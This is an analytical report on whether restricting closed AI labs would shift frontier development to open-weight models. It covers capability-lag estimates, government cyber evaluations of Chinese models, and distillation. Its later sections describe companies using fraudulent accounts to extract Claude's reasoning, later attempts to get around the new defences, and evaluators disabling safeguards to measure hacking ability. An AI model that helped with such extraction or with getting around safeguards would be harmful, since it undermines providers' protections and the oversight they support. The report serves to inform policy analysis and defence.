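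Restricting Anthropic or OpenAI could make chips cheaper to rent, though it would not give Moonshot a licence to rent them. Bloomberg described the reverse case in *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (The Business Times). Asian data centres that expected to lose Chinese customers offered their capacity to American buyers, and the rent for Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in November. The rent had already been falling in October, and the figures come from a start-up building an exchange for computing capacity. If a government stopped closed labs from training, they might keep their chips to serve customers, but any chips they gave up would likewise become cheaper for everyone else allowed to rent them. While the rental rule stands, that mainly means open-weight developers outside China, such as Mistral, Nvidia and Amazon,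 and Washington could extend the restriction to the American ones.

### Researchers

Woodward and Rogoyski write that research staff account for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a frontier model, and that money alone does not buy the leading labs' accumulated know-how. A few experienced people could therefore help an open-weight developer disproportionately. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in 2025 alone, according to Stanford AI Index figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 cannot have caused this decline, which came before it.

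The June directive put direct pressure on foreign researchers by barring Anthropic's own foreign employees from the two models. The government exempted them from the ban on Mythos 5 two weeks later, before many could have changed jobs or countries. A permanent ban would give them a strong reason to leave, but a testing requirement would not, because it applies to a model regardless of the nationality of the people working on it.

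Researchers who leave a restricted lab also have many places to go besides an open-weight developer, including other closed labs, universities and companies that build products on existing models. Some choose open-weight work even when no restriction pushes them to. Mira Murati left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Thinking Machines, which now publishes the weights of its Inkling models. But joining one of the leading Chinese developers would be a much bigger change for an engineer in San Francisco. American stem cell scientists faced a similar choice after 2001, and much of their work resumed in the United States with other funders.

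### Who pays for open-weight models

A company that publishes its weights gives away an expensive product, so most open-weight developers fund the work from another business. In an analysis summarised by the Japanese technology site @IT, the research firm RedMonk says that Alibaba and Google use their models to attract cloud customers, Nvidia hopes to sell more chips, and IBM sells consulting and software around its Granite models. China also supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion. RedMonk considers start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot the most precarious, because they have no large business to fund their models.

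A restriction on closed labs would affect these sources of money differently:

| Source of money | Example | Likely effect of restricting closed labs |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud sales | Alibaba | More demand for hosted open-weight models |
| Chip sales | Nvidia | Fewer sales to restricted labs, so a stronger reason to create other customers |
| Consulting and software | IBM | Little change |
| State support | China's fund | More, if governments fear depending on foreign models |
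| API sales and venture capital | Moonshot | More customers, but investors still need a way to profit |

Venture capital is the least likely to follow. Woodward and Rogoyski report that private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, and that Anthropic alone raised $65 billion in May 2026. Investors accept the high valuations of closed labs because those labs sell something that customers cannot download for free. If a restriction ruined that business, investors might put their money into chips, power stations or something unrelated to AI rather than into a company that gives its main product away.

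Financial markets appear to react differently to open and closed models. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, measured how long-term American bond yields (the interest rates that bonds pay at their current price) changed from 15 trading days before a model release to 15 after it. He studied 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 of them open-weight. Government bond yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about as much around the median open-weight one. Many of these six-week windows overlap, so he also ran a regression that divides each day's movement among the releases near it, and the pattern held. The difference between the two groups was more reliable than the rise around open-weight releases, which some tests could not distinguish from the general trend. Neither the models' performance nor their distance from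 the frontier explained the difference.

One explanation Björkegren considers is that open-weight releases lead firms to borrow to invest, for example in their own computing clusters. Money would then follow open-weight models, but much of it would pay for running and adapting them. Investors may also have changed their minds about who will profit from AI, or other news may have moved bond prices around the release dates. The study does not test what happens when a government restricts closed labs, and bond yields cannot show which developers receive funding.

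### National AI programmes

The suspension of Fable 5 gave other governments a new argument for funding their own models. Within two days, people in India were proposing a $5 billion annual fund and calling for a turn to open-source models (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*). In Britain, a minister who was asked in the House of Lords about dependence on American companies stressed the need for domestic AI capability (Computer Weekly, *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*).

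Evidence that the suspension moved money is harder to find. Business Today's *India accelerates AI development by backing 12 AI projects* connects the Indian government's support for those projects to the suspension. Nearly half of the support, 10.6 billion rupees (a little over $100 million), goes to BharatGen, a university-led consortium that will build open-weight models. But the Indian cabinet had approved the programme's whole budget of 104 billion rupees in March 2024. *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026) reports that the government was already looking to increase the budget for the next phase when the suspension came.

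New money may still come later. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the suspension with American control of GPS. The United States could deny the civilian signal in a crisis, and that possibility was enough for China to build BeiDou and for Europe, an American ally, to build Galileo. Galileo's first services began only in 2016, so such a shift can take more than a decade.

Funding also limits what national programmes can do. Support for all 12 Indian projects totals 21.9 billion rupees, less than $300 million, while a single frontier training programme costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Paras Chopra, who runs an Indian AI research lab, called building a model like Fable 5 "a compute and funding game" in Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate*. Woodward and Rogoyski report that about 70% of national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, usually an American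 one, and that most countries fine-tune existing open-weight models instead of training models from scratch.

### Reasons to publish the weights

Open-weight developers have lately been releasing their models less freely, even without a restriction on their closed rivals. Meta kept Muse Spark, the successor to Llama, closed. Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and K3. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8 under a permissive licence, but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version, according to @IT. Alibaba then offered Qwen 4 only through its API. RedMonk suggests that the uncertain economics of open weights may partly explain why some developers have turned to closed models.

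A restriction on closed labs could make open-weight developers more likely to stop publishing their best models. A company that is behind has good reason to publish its weights, because free downloads win it attention and customers that an inferior paid product would not. If Anthropic and OpenAI had to stop, Moonshot or Alibaba might end up with the best model available and decide to keep its weights private and charge for access. Capability work would then have moved to another closed model. Some open-weight releases would continue, because Nvidia would still want to sell chips and China might still want foreign developers to depend on Chinese models.

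The prospect of regulation might also push companies to release model weights sooner. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large online forum for people who run open-weight models on their own computers. Some members believed that companies release weights partly to get ahead of lawmakers, since "enforcement becomes pointless" once everyone has a copy. The study did not test whether any company acted for this reason, and Meta's turn to closed models suggests that commercial reasons matter more.

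### Adapting models and advancing the frontier

The forum also shows how much people can do with a model that someone else has trained. Lee and colleagues selected 134 posts and 2,270 comments from March 2023 to January 2025 and sorted them by theme. Members fine-tuned models, compressed them to fit on home computers, wrote the software that runs them and tested one another's claims. When the creator of a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM could not afford to make larger versions, other members donated computing power and trained versions with up to 30 billion parameters. Nobody coordinated this work centrally, so a restriction on a few companies would hardly interrupt it.

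Members did not think they could train a leading model themselves. One wrote that it was no longer possible to create a good model in a garage or a small university lab. Another pointed out that OpenAI learns what people want from the enormous number of conversations on ChatGPT, which open-weight developers cannot match. Displaced users could reduce that disadvantage by moving to an open-weight developer's own API, but a developer learns almost nothing from people who run its model on their own machines.

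Adapting a model and advancing the frontier therefore require very different resources:

| Work | Approximate cost | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Small-scale fine-tuning and compression | Donated or home computers | Volunteers, researchers, start-ups |
| Fine-tuning for a national language or a profession | Under $10 million per model | Companies and most governments |
| Matching a model that cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 | Under $10 million in 2026 | Well-funded start-ups and governments |
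| Training a new frontier model | Hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps $1–3 billion by late 2027 | Companies with large clusters and experienced staff |

Most developers who lost access to a closed model could start the first two kinds of work almost immediately. Only a few companies could do the last kind, and the main Chinese candidates are short of the chips they would need.

A long halt would make it easier for other developers to catch up. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a government halted frontier development at a model that cost $400 million to train, matching that model two years later would cost about $50 million, assuming algorithms kept improving at the same rate without the restricted labs. Many more developers could afford that, but surpassing the model would still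 take larger and more expensive training runs.

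## How far open-weight models are behind

If a government halted the leading closed labs, how long others took to catch up would depend first on how far behind they were. Researchers measure this gap as a capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 vary from about two to ten months, mostly because they use different tests and define matching differently.

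### How researchers measure the lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to find how long an open-weight model took to match a closed model's score, then average the gaps over many pairs of models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scored 150.0 on it. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, a lag of more than eight months.

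People waited eight months for an open-weight model as good as GPT-5, but GPT-5's level remained close to the best available until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. When Kimi K2.6 came out, it was therefore as good as the best closed model of five months earlier.

Epoch researchers Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson measure the lag in the second way. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. This lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, so the average is longer than it would be if measured only on release days.

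The average lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Benchmark scores are uncertain, so Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the results. They treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples. That is generous, because a model that loses in 95% of them still counts. When they instead required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months.

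The best closed model was ahead by eight points on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 7 to 11. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an eight-point gap is about seven months, which is closer to the stricter estimate than to the headline figure.

Epoch AI earlier estimated the average lag at three months, or about seven points, for January 2023 to October 2025. The rise from three months to four is too small to establish a trend, because an average over almost three years hides large swings. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses the WeirdML test, reports that Llama 3 405B, the first open-weight model to match GPT-4's capability, came more than a year after it. DeepSeek's R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came only four months after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model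 in September 2024.

### How the lag changes with the test and the release date

GLM-5.2, the model that Z.ai launched during the suspension of Claude Fable 5, shows how much the choice of test matters. Three evaluators tested it or analysed its scores, and each identified a closed model of similar ability:

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a mix of public benchmarks | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
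| UK institute's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| US centre's cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| US centre's tests in all subjects | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| UK institute's simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

The first figure comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). The others come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test AI models. All five figures describe the same model in the same summer, but the longest is twice the shortest.

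The release date matters less, but waiting for the weights can add to the lag, by a day for GLM-5.2 and up to twelve days for K3.1 Pro. Z.ai delayed the weights for GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. For measuring what people can download, the relevant date is the day the weights appear. A Chinese model whose weights stay private, as Qwen4-Max's may, shortens China's lag but not the open-weight lag.

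### The government estimates

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from problems for technically minded beginners to ones that usually require ten years' experience. V4-Pro did about as well on these as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also ran each model ten times on a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish.

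V4-Pro did much worse on the range than in the headline result. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released seven months earlier and which was not at the cyber frontier even then, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the frontier on that test. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them. It also says it probably underestimated both open-weight models slightly because it did not tune its setup to them.

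CAISI's estimates of the overall lag are longer. In its evaluation of V4-Pro, CAISI (2026) treats models like pupils taking an exam. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Under CAISI's scoring, a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to five subjects (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics). It then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a day earlier, scored 1,260, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93%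 of the time.

CAISI concluded that V4-Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its report, V4-Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI's trend lines compare Chinese models with American ones rather than open models with closed ones, but the comparison suits this question because the leading Chinese models CAISI tested were open-weight.

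The pattern was similar for Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI evaluated in November 2025 without estimating a lag in months. The model scored within a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, and slightly above it on one set of mathematics problems. On CVE-Bench, a hacking test, it scored 50.5% against GPT-5's 65.6%.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The two government bodies tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the deadline it had set for publishing the weights. K3 was the strongest open-weight model either body had tested on cyber tasks, but CAISI (2026) reports that it was still well below the best closed models.

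The first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage of turning a vulnerability into a working attack, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the target. The second was "The Last Ones", a cyber range that AISI had also used to test GLM-5.2. It simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours in total.

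| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Arbitrary code execution | Not stated | 0 of 41 tasks | About 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the range | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the range | Not stated | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

The American average on ExploitBench is from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. One complete attack in ten is still significant, because it means K3 can sometimes break into a small, poorly defended company network on its own once someone has given it initial access. However, the simulation is easier than a real attack because it has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers put there on purpose. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the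 security company Irregular, reached similar conclusions. K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, which had solved nothing in one of Irregular's test suites, but K3 had no verified successes on the company's hardest set.

The evaluators turned off the American models' system-level safeguards, such as filters that block hacking requests, to measure the most those models could do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. People who can only reach the closed models through public APIs cannot turn the safeguards off, so for them the difference in usable hacking ability is smaller than the table suggests.

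K3's overall cyber rating is also less certain than other models' ratings because it comes from ExploitBench alone. The assessment does not give the lag in months.

These results do not clearly support Woodward and Rogoyski's conclusion that the gap, though real, is narrowing. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published two weeks earlier, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, a difference of about 36 points. In the later results, K3 was 44 points behind the average of the best American models. The settings may have differed, since GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the later results.

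### Whether public benchmarks flatter open-weight models

Many people suspect that open-weight models look better on public benchmarks than they are in use, because developers can train them, deliberately or by accident, on problems that resemble the published tests. Epoch mentions this as one reason its own estimate of the lag may be too short. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, although both showed essentially the same trend over time.

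Chinese developers have strong reasons to aim for high public benchmark scores, which Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues directly affect their share prices and help them raise money. It adds that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. Since it describes mild forms of this as standard practice across the industry, closed models' scores are probably inflated too. Public scores therefore understate the gap between open-weight and closed models only if open-weight developers do this more.

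CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest that public benchmarks might understate how far open-weight models are behind. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, which CAISI has not published and which asks a model to rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

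Poor hosting could produce a similar result. People who run private tests often use outside inference providers to keep their questions secret, and some providers may run a model badly. Poor hosting does not explain CAISI's findings, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first reproduced two of Z.ai's reported scores. CAISI has a stake in the outcome, because part of its job is to advance American leadership in AI. But it chose its benchmarks for V4-Pro before seeing the results, which limits how far it could have selected unfavourable ones.

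The type of task matters at least as much as whether the test is public. K3 did badly on ExploitBench even though that test is public. Open-weight models nearly match closed ones on short questions with definite answers, where almost every leading model now scores above 90%. They are further behind on work that takes many steps. Mozilla announced in a July 2026 report that the performance gap had narrowed to 3%. Carey points out in *Mozilla Report* that Mozilla's report also lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of long computer tasks, and the best open-weight model at 67.9%.

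None of these tests measures use directly, and a gap on a hard private test may not matter in ordinary work. The developers in Hua's study merged about as many of their changes without Claude Fable 5 as with it. The claim is well supported for long, difficult tasks, but open-weight models may be less far behind on routine work than the private tests suggest.

### Which lag matters for the displacement argument

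A user who loses access to one closed model compares open-weight models with the best closed model still on sale, on their own task and at the price they would pay. The lag behind the frontier is therefore often the wrong measure for the first premise, that users move. For translation or simple programming, open-weight models may already have caught up.

The third premise requires a different measure because it concerns how soon open-weight models would reach the capabilities that a restriction holds back. If those capabilities are dangerous, the best guide is the lag on long cyber tasks, measured with the closed models' safeguards off and counted from the day the weights are public. AISI treats this lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. On AISI's simulated network attack, the lag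 was just under seven months for GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026. The true lag may be longer because closed labs hold back some of their most capable models, and the public indexes and government tests don't include models that nobody outside the company can use.

### Whether the lag is growing

Open-weight models' lag in cyber ability appeared to be shrinking until the summer of 2026. In April, however, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match them.

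The later estimates are slightly longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, gives two. One, dated 16 October, puts GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on an index of cyber ability, six to seven months behind on that index. The other, from September, finds a lag of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly, but that test uses only 60 photographs of three pieces. Epoch's cyber index uses different tests from AISI's, so the change from 4–7 months to 6–7 months is weak evidence that the lag grew.

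An estimate that open-weight models are up to nine months behind has also circulated since late November. It comes from Tom's Hardware, which cites an estimate of three to six months, attributes it to Mozilla, and suggests that obstacles to distillation could increase the gap to nine. Tom's Hardware gives no measurement or calculation for the nine-month figure, and it describes Epoch's result for cyber ability as a gap in overall intelligence.

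The same article reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. About three months earlier, in August, Kimi K3 had scored 60, three points below Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between, so the two gaps are not directly comparable. The new tests appear to be harder, particularly for Chinese models, which probably explains why Moonshot's newer model scored 13 points lower than its predecessor. Some of the increase in the gap, from 3 points to 18, may be real, because the American labs also released stronger models that autumn, but how much cannot be measured from these scores.

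The lag is probably growing as of early December 2026, though nobody has published a before-and-after comparison using a single method. K3.1 Pro is still the best open-weight model on public benchmarks, and by Epoch's method the lag grows each day until a better one appears. Z.ai has delayed GLM-5.5, possibly into 2027, and Kimi K4 may not arrive until mid-2027. If no other developer overtook K3.1 Pro before then, the lag would grow by more than seven months, counted from the release of K3.1 Pro's weights. DeepSeek could end that growth much sooner by releasing V4.1-Pro.

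## Distillation, and whether open models would advance without a moving frontier

Every estimate of the capability lag comes from a period in which closed labs kept releasing better models. If closed labs stopped, open-weight developers might continue at the same speed and take the lead within months, or they might stall because they would have no stronger model to learn from. The best-documented way they learn from closed labs is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

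### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at fixing software bugs. It could distil that skill from a stronger closed model in four steps:

1. Collect many thousands of prompts, each with a faulty program and a request to repair it.
2. Send the prompts to the stronger model (the teacher) and save its answers, with any reasoning it writes out before answering.
3. Run each repaired program against tests, and throw away the failures and duplicates.
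4. Fine-tune the weaker model (the student) on what is left.

In the last step, the student learns to predict the teacher's text just as it learned to predict ordinary text in its first training. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. If the student gives that token a 10% chance, it adds 2.3 to the loss. If the student gives it 80%, it adds only 0.2.

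In an older form of distillation, the student model was trained to match the teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, APIs do not reveal enough for that, so developers work from the teacher's text alone. The teacher can also grade the student's answers or write practice problems for it.

A published paper might describe a design that needs less computation, but its readers still have to build and train the model themselves. The best models now depend on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Interconnects points out that generating these attempts takes most of the computation and that another model's answers cannot replace them. A developer that distils therefore still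 needs a lot of chips for this stage.

### What distillation transfers

Early attempts at distillation copied style better than ability. In 2023 Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley fine-tuned open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers, and the models picked up its confident manner but not its knowledge. Human raters thought their answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but the models barely improved on tasks that the training examples did not cover.

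Distillation became more powerful once models wrote out their reasoning. In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's reasoning, and the resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems in an American mathematics competition. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning on its own attempts solved 47%. DeepSeek had all of R1's reasoning because it owned the model.

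Closed American models can be useful teachers too. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on reasoning from three of them. This raised the student's score on school-level word problems from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, whereas training on questions and answers alone raised it to only 3%. The very low starting score suggests part of the gain came from learning to set out an answer properly. Reasoning added much less on harder mathematics, where the student scored 12% to 16% with it and 11% with answers alone.

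*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that distillation helped in most of the settings it tested, but made the student worse on some tasks. All of these experiments used students far smaller than Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. They show that distilling reasoning can transfer skills, but not how much a leading open-weight developer gains from it.

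### Accusations and denials

OpenAI and Microsoft investigated DeepSeek soon after R1 came out. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that in February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek was still extracting results from American models, using increasingly sophisticated methods.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the companies got access through resellers that spread requests over many accounts.

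| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |

In September, Anthropic reported a considerably higher total of nearly 200 million suspect exchanges and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among the developers responsible, according to The Business Times. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that Alibaba accounted for 151 million of them.

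The Trump administration made similar accusations. In July Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, threatened sanctions against Chinese firms whose covert distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named six companies and claimed that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

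None of the three companies Anthropic accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. That claim disputes how much distillation contributed, but even if it is true, Moonshot could still have trained on Claude's answers. China's government rejected the accusations and promised countermeasures if Washington used such accusations to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

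In talks with American officials in July, Chinese regulators called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but made no firm commitment. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries Reuters' account of the talks, notes that distillation is not illegal in itself. American developers also use it, and Thinking Machines reportedly generated early training data for Inkling with several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The American complaint is mainly about false accounts and broken terms of service, and developers don't need false accounts to use open-weight models.

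### How much capability distillation supplied

There is strong evidence that Chinese developers distilled American models. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular researchers and that other companies saw the same people on their platforms. It has not published the underlying records, and it supports export controls that these accusations help to justify. But employees of Chinese AI companies have since described their own distillation work to reporters, and Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found the practice there too.

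The number of exchanges is a much weaker guide to how much the models improved. Interconnects estimates that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3, an American open model, used 20 billion tokens for a comparable stage of its training, so those exchanges were enough to make a real difference. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. Interconnects doubted that distillation was crucial to any of the three companies, or that anyone could easily measure its effect in months. But it reached that view in February, when the known total of exchanges was less than a tenth of September's.

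The federal agencies go much further and describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns and do not compare models trained with and without the distilled data. Some of their details are also doubtful. For example, they list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but the original R1 came out seven months before GPT-5. They may mean later versions of R1 and V3.

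The agencies also say Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because of the suspension, Moonshot had less than three weeks of ordinary access to Fable 5 before it launched K3 in mid-July. That might have been enough for some late fine-tuning, but Fable 5 can't have shaped most of K3.

According to ChinaTalk's summary of an analysis by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation lets Chinese labs make up 6.5 of those months. The estimate relies on a few pieces of evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1, and how much distillation improves a small model may be a poor guide to how much it improves a large one.

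DeepSeek staff reportedly made a lower estimate, calculating that a complete block on distillation would widen the gap to nine months, from between three and six. This comes from one source in a report by The Information, which the South Korean broadcaster SBS relayed. The nine-month figure in Tom's Hardware probably comes from the same calculation. By this estimate, distillation narrows the gap by three to six months. DeepSeek knows its own training data better than any outsider, but nobody has published the calculation.

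### The October 2026 defences

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for patterns of requests that suggest extraction. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) claims that new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. Anthropic restricts how users can handle Claude's reasoning, blocks requests that try to extract it, and bans or limits repeat offenders, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. OpenAI reports that its own testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

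Anthropic's 90% figure refers to reasoning tokens, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, so it doesn't show that distillers learn 90% less from Claude. Anthropic also can't count extraction it fails to detect, and it expects attackers to find ways around the new measures.

Hiding a model's reasoning protects some skills better than others. *DistillGuard* (2026) tried nine defences on three tests. Removing the reasoning reduced the effectiveness of distillation in mathematics to 46% of the undefended level. None of the other 26 combinations of defence and test had a substantial effect, including removing the reasoning on a coding test. The experiment used a small teacher and student from the same model family and did not try to get around the defences. Still, the result fits ChinaTalk's observation that a coding agent's actions stay visible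 even when its reasoning is hidden. A developer can save those actions and the finished code, test the code, and train on whatever works.

### Other ways of following the leader

Distillation is only one of the benefits of being behind. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and ones derived from the United States. The second group includes capabilities gained through espionage, smuggled chips and practice tasks bought from the suppliers that American labs use.

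ChinaTalk compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who meets less wind by riding close behind the leader. The labs can learn which methods work without paying for the failed experiments, and can buy training data months later at a lower price. Even a perfect defence against distillation would leave these advantages in place, but a pause at the closed labs would gradually remove most of them.

### When open-weight models would draw level

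In a simplified case, the closed frontier gains 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and open-weight models trail by four months, or about 4.7 points.

If open-weight developers advance independently of the closed labs, they keep gaining 14 points a year. If those labs pause completely, open-weight developers catch up in four months and then take the lead. If closed progress only falls by half, to 7 points a year, the gap closes at 7 points a year and catching up takes eight months.

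Now suppose that open models only follow, so that the best one always matches the closed frontier of four months earlier. If the closed frontier pauses completely, open models catch up in four months and then stop improving. If its pace halves, theirs also halves four months later, and the gap shrinks to 2.3 points but never closes.

Reality is probably somewhere in between. Let a be the share of open-weight progress that is homegrown, and suppose that the rest rises and falls with the speed of the closed frontier. If a restriction cuts closed progress by a fraction s, closed models gain 14(1 − s) points a year and open-weight models gain 14[a + (1 − a)(1 − s)]. The difference is 14·a·s, so open-weight models that start L months behind draw level after

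T = L / (a·s) months.

| Open-weight progress | Full pause | Closed progress halved | Position after a 12-month full pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (a = 1) | Level in 4 months | Level in 8 months | 9.3 points ahead |
| Half homegrown | Level in 8 months | Level in 16 months | 2.3 points ahead |
| A quarter homegrown | Level in 16 months | Level in 32 months | 1.2 points behind |
| Only follows, four months later | Level in 4 months, then stops | Never level | Level |

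The result depends as much on *a* as on the lag. If the lag is six months and half of the progress is homegrown, the formula gives twelve months for a full pause, the same as the calculation in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

The two middle rows are based on the assumption that open-weight developers lose the closed labs' help as soon as those labs slow down. That assumption fits an order like the suspension of Fable 5, which also made the model unavailable for distillation. A ban on training new models would leave the existing ones on sale, so open-weight developers could keep distilling them until they caught up. They would have to rely on their own work only after that.

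Suppose, using IFP's figures, that Chinese developers are 6.5 months behind and would be 13 months behind without distillation. If closed labs stopped training but kept selling their models, Chinese developers would reach the closed labs' level in 6.5 months through distillation. Their independent work would not reach that level until month 13, so for about half a year they could only match the closed labs. They would then take the lead, provided they had enough chips to keep up their normal pace.

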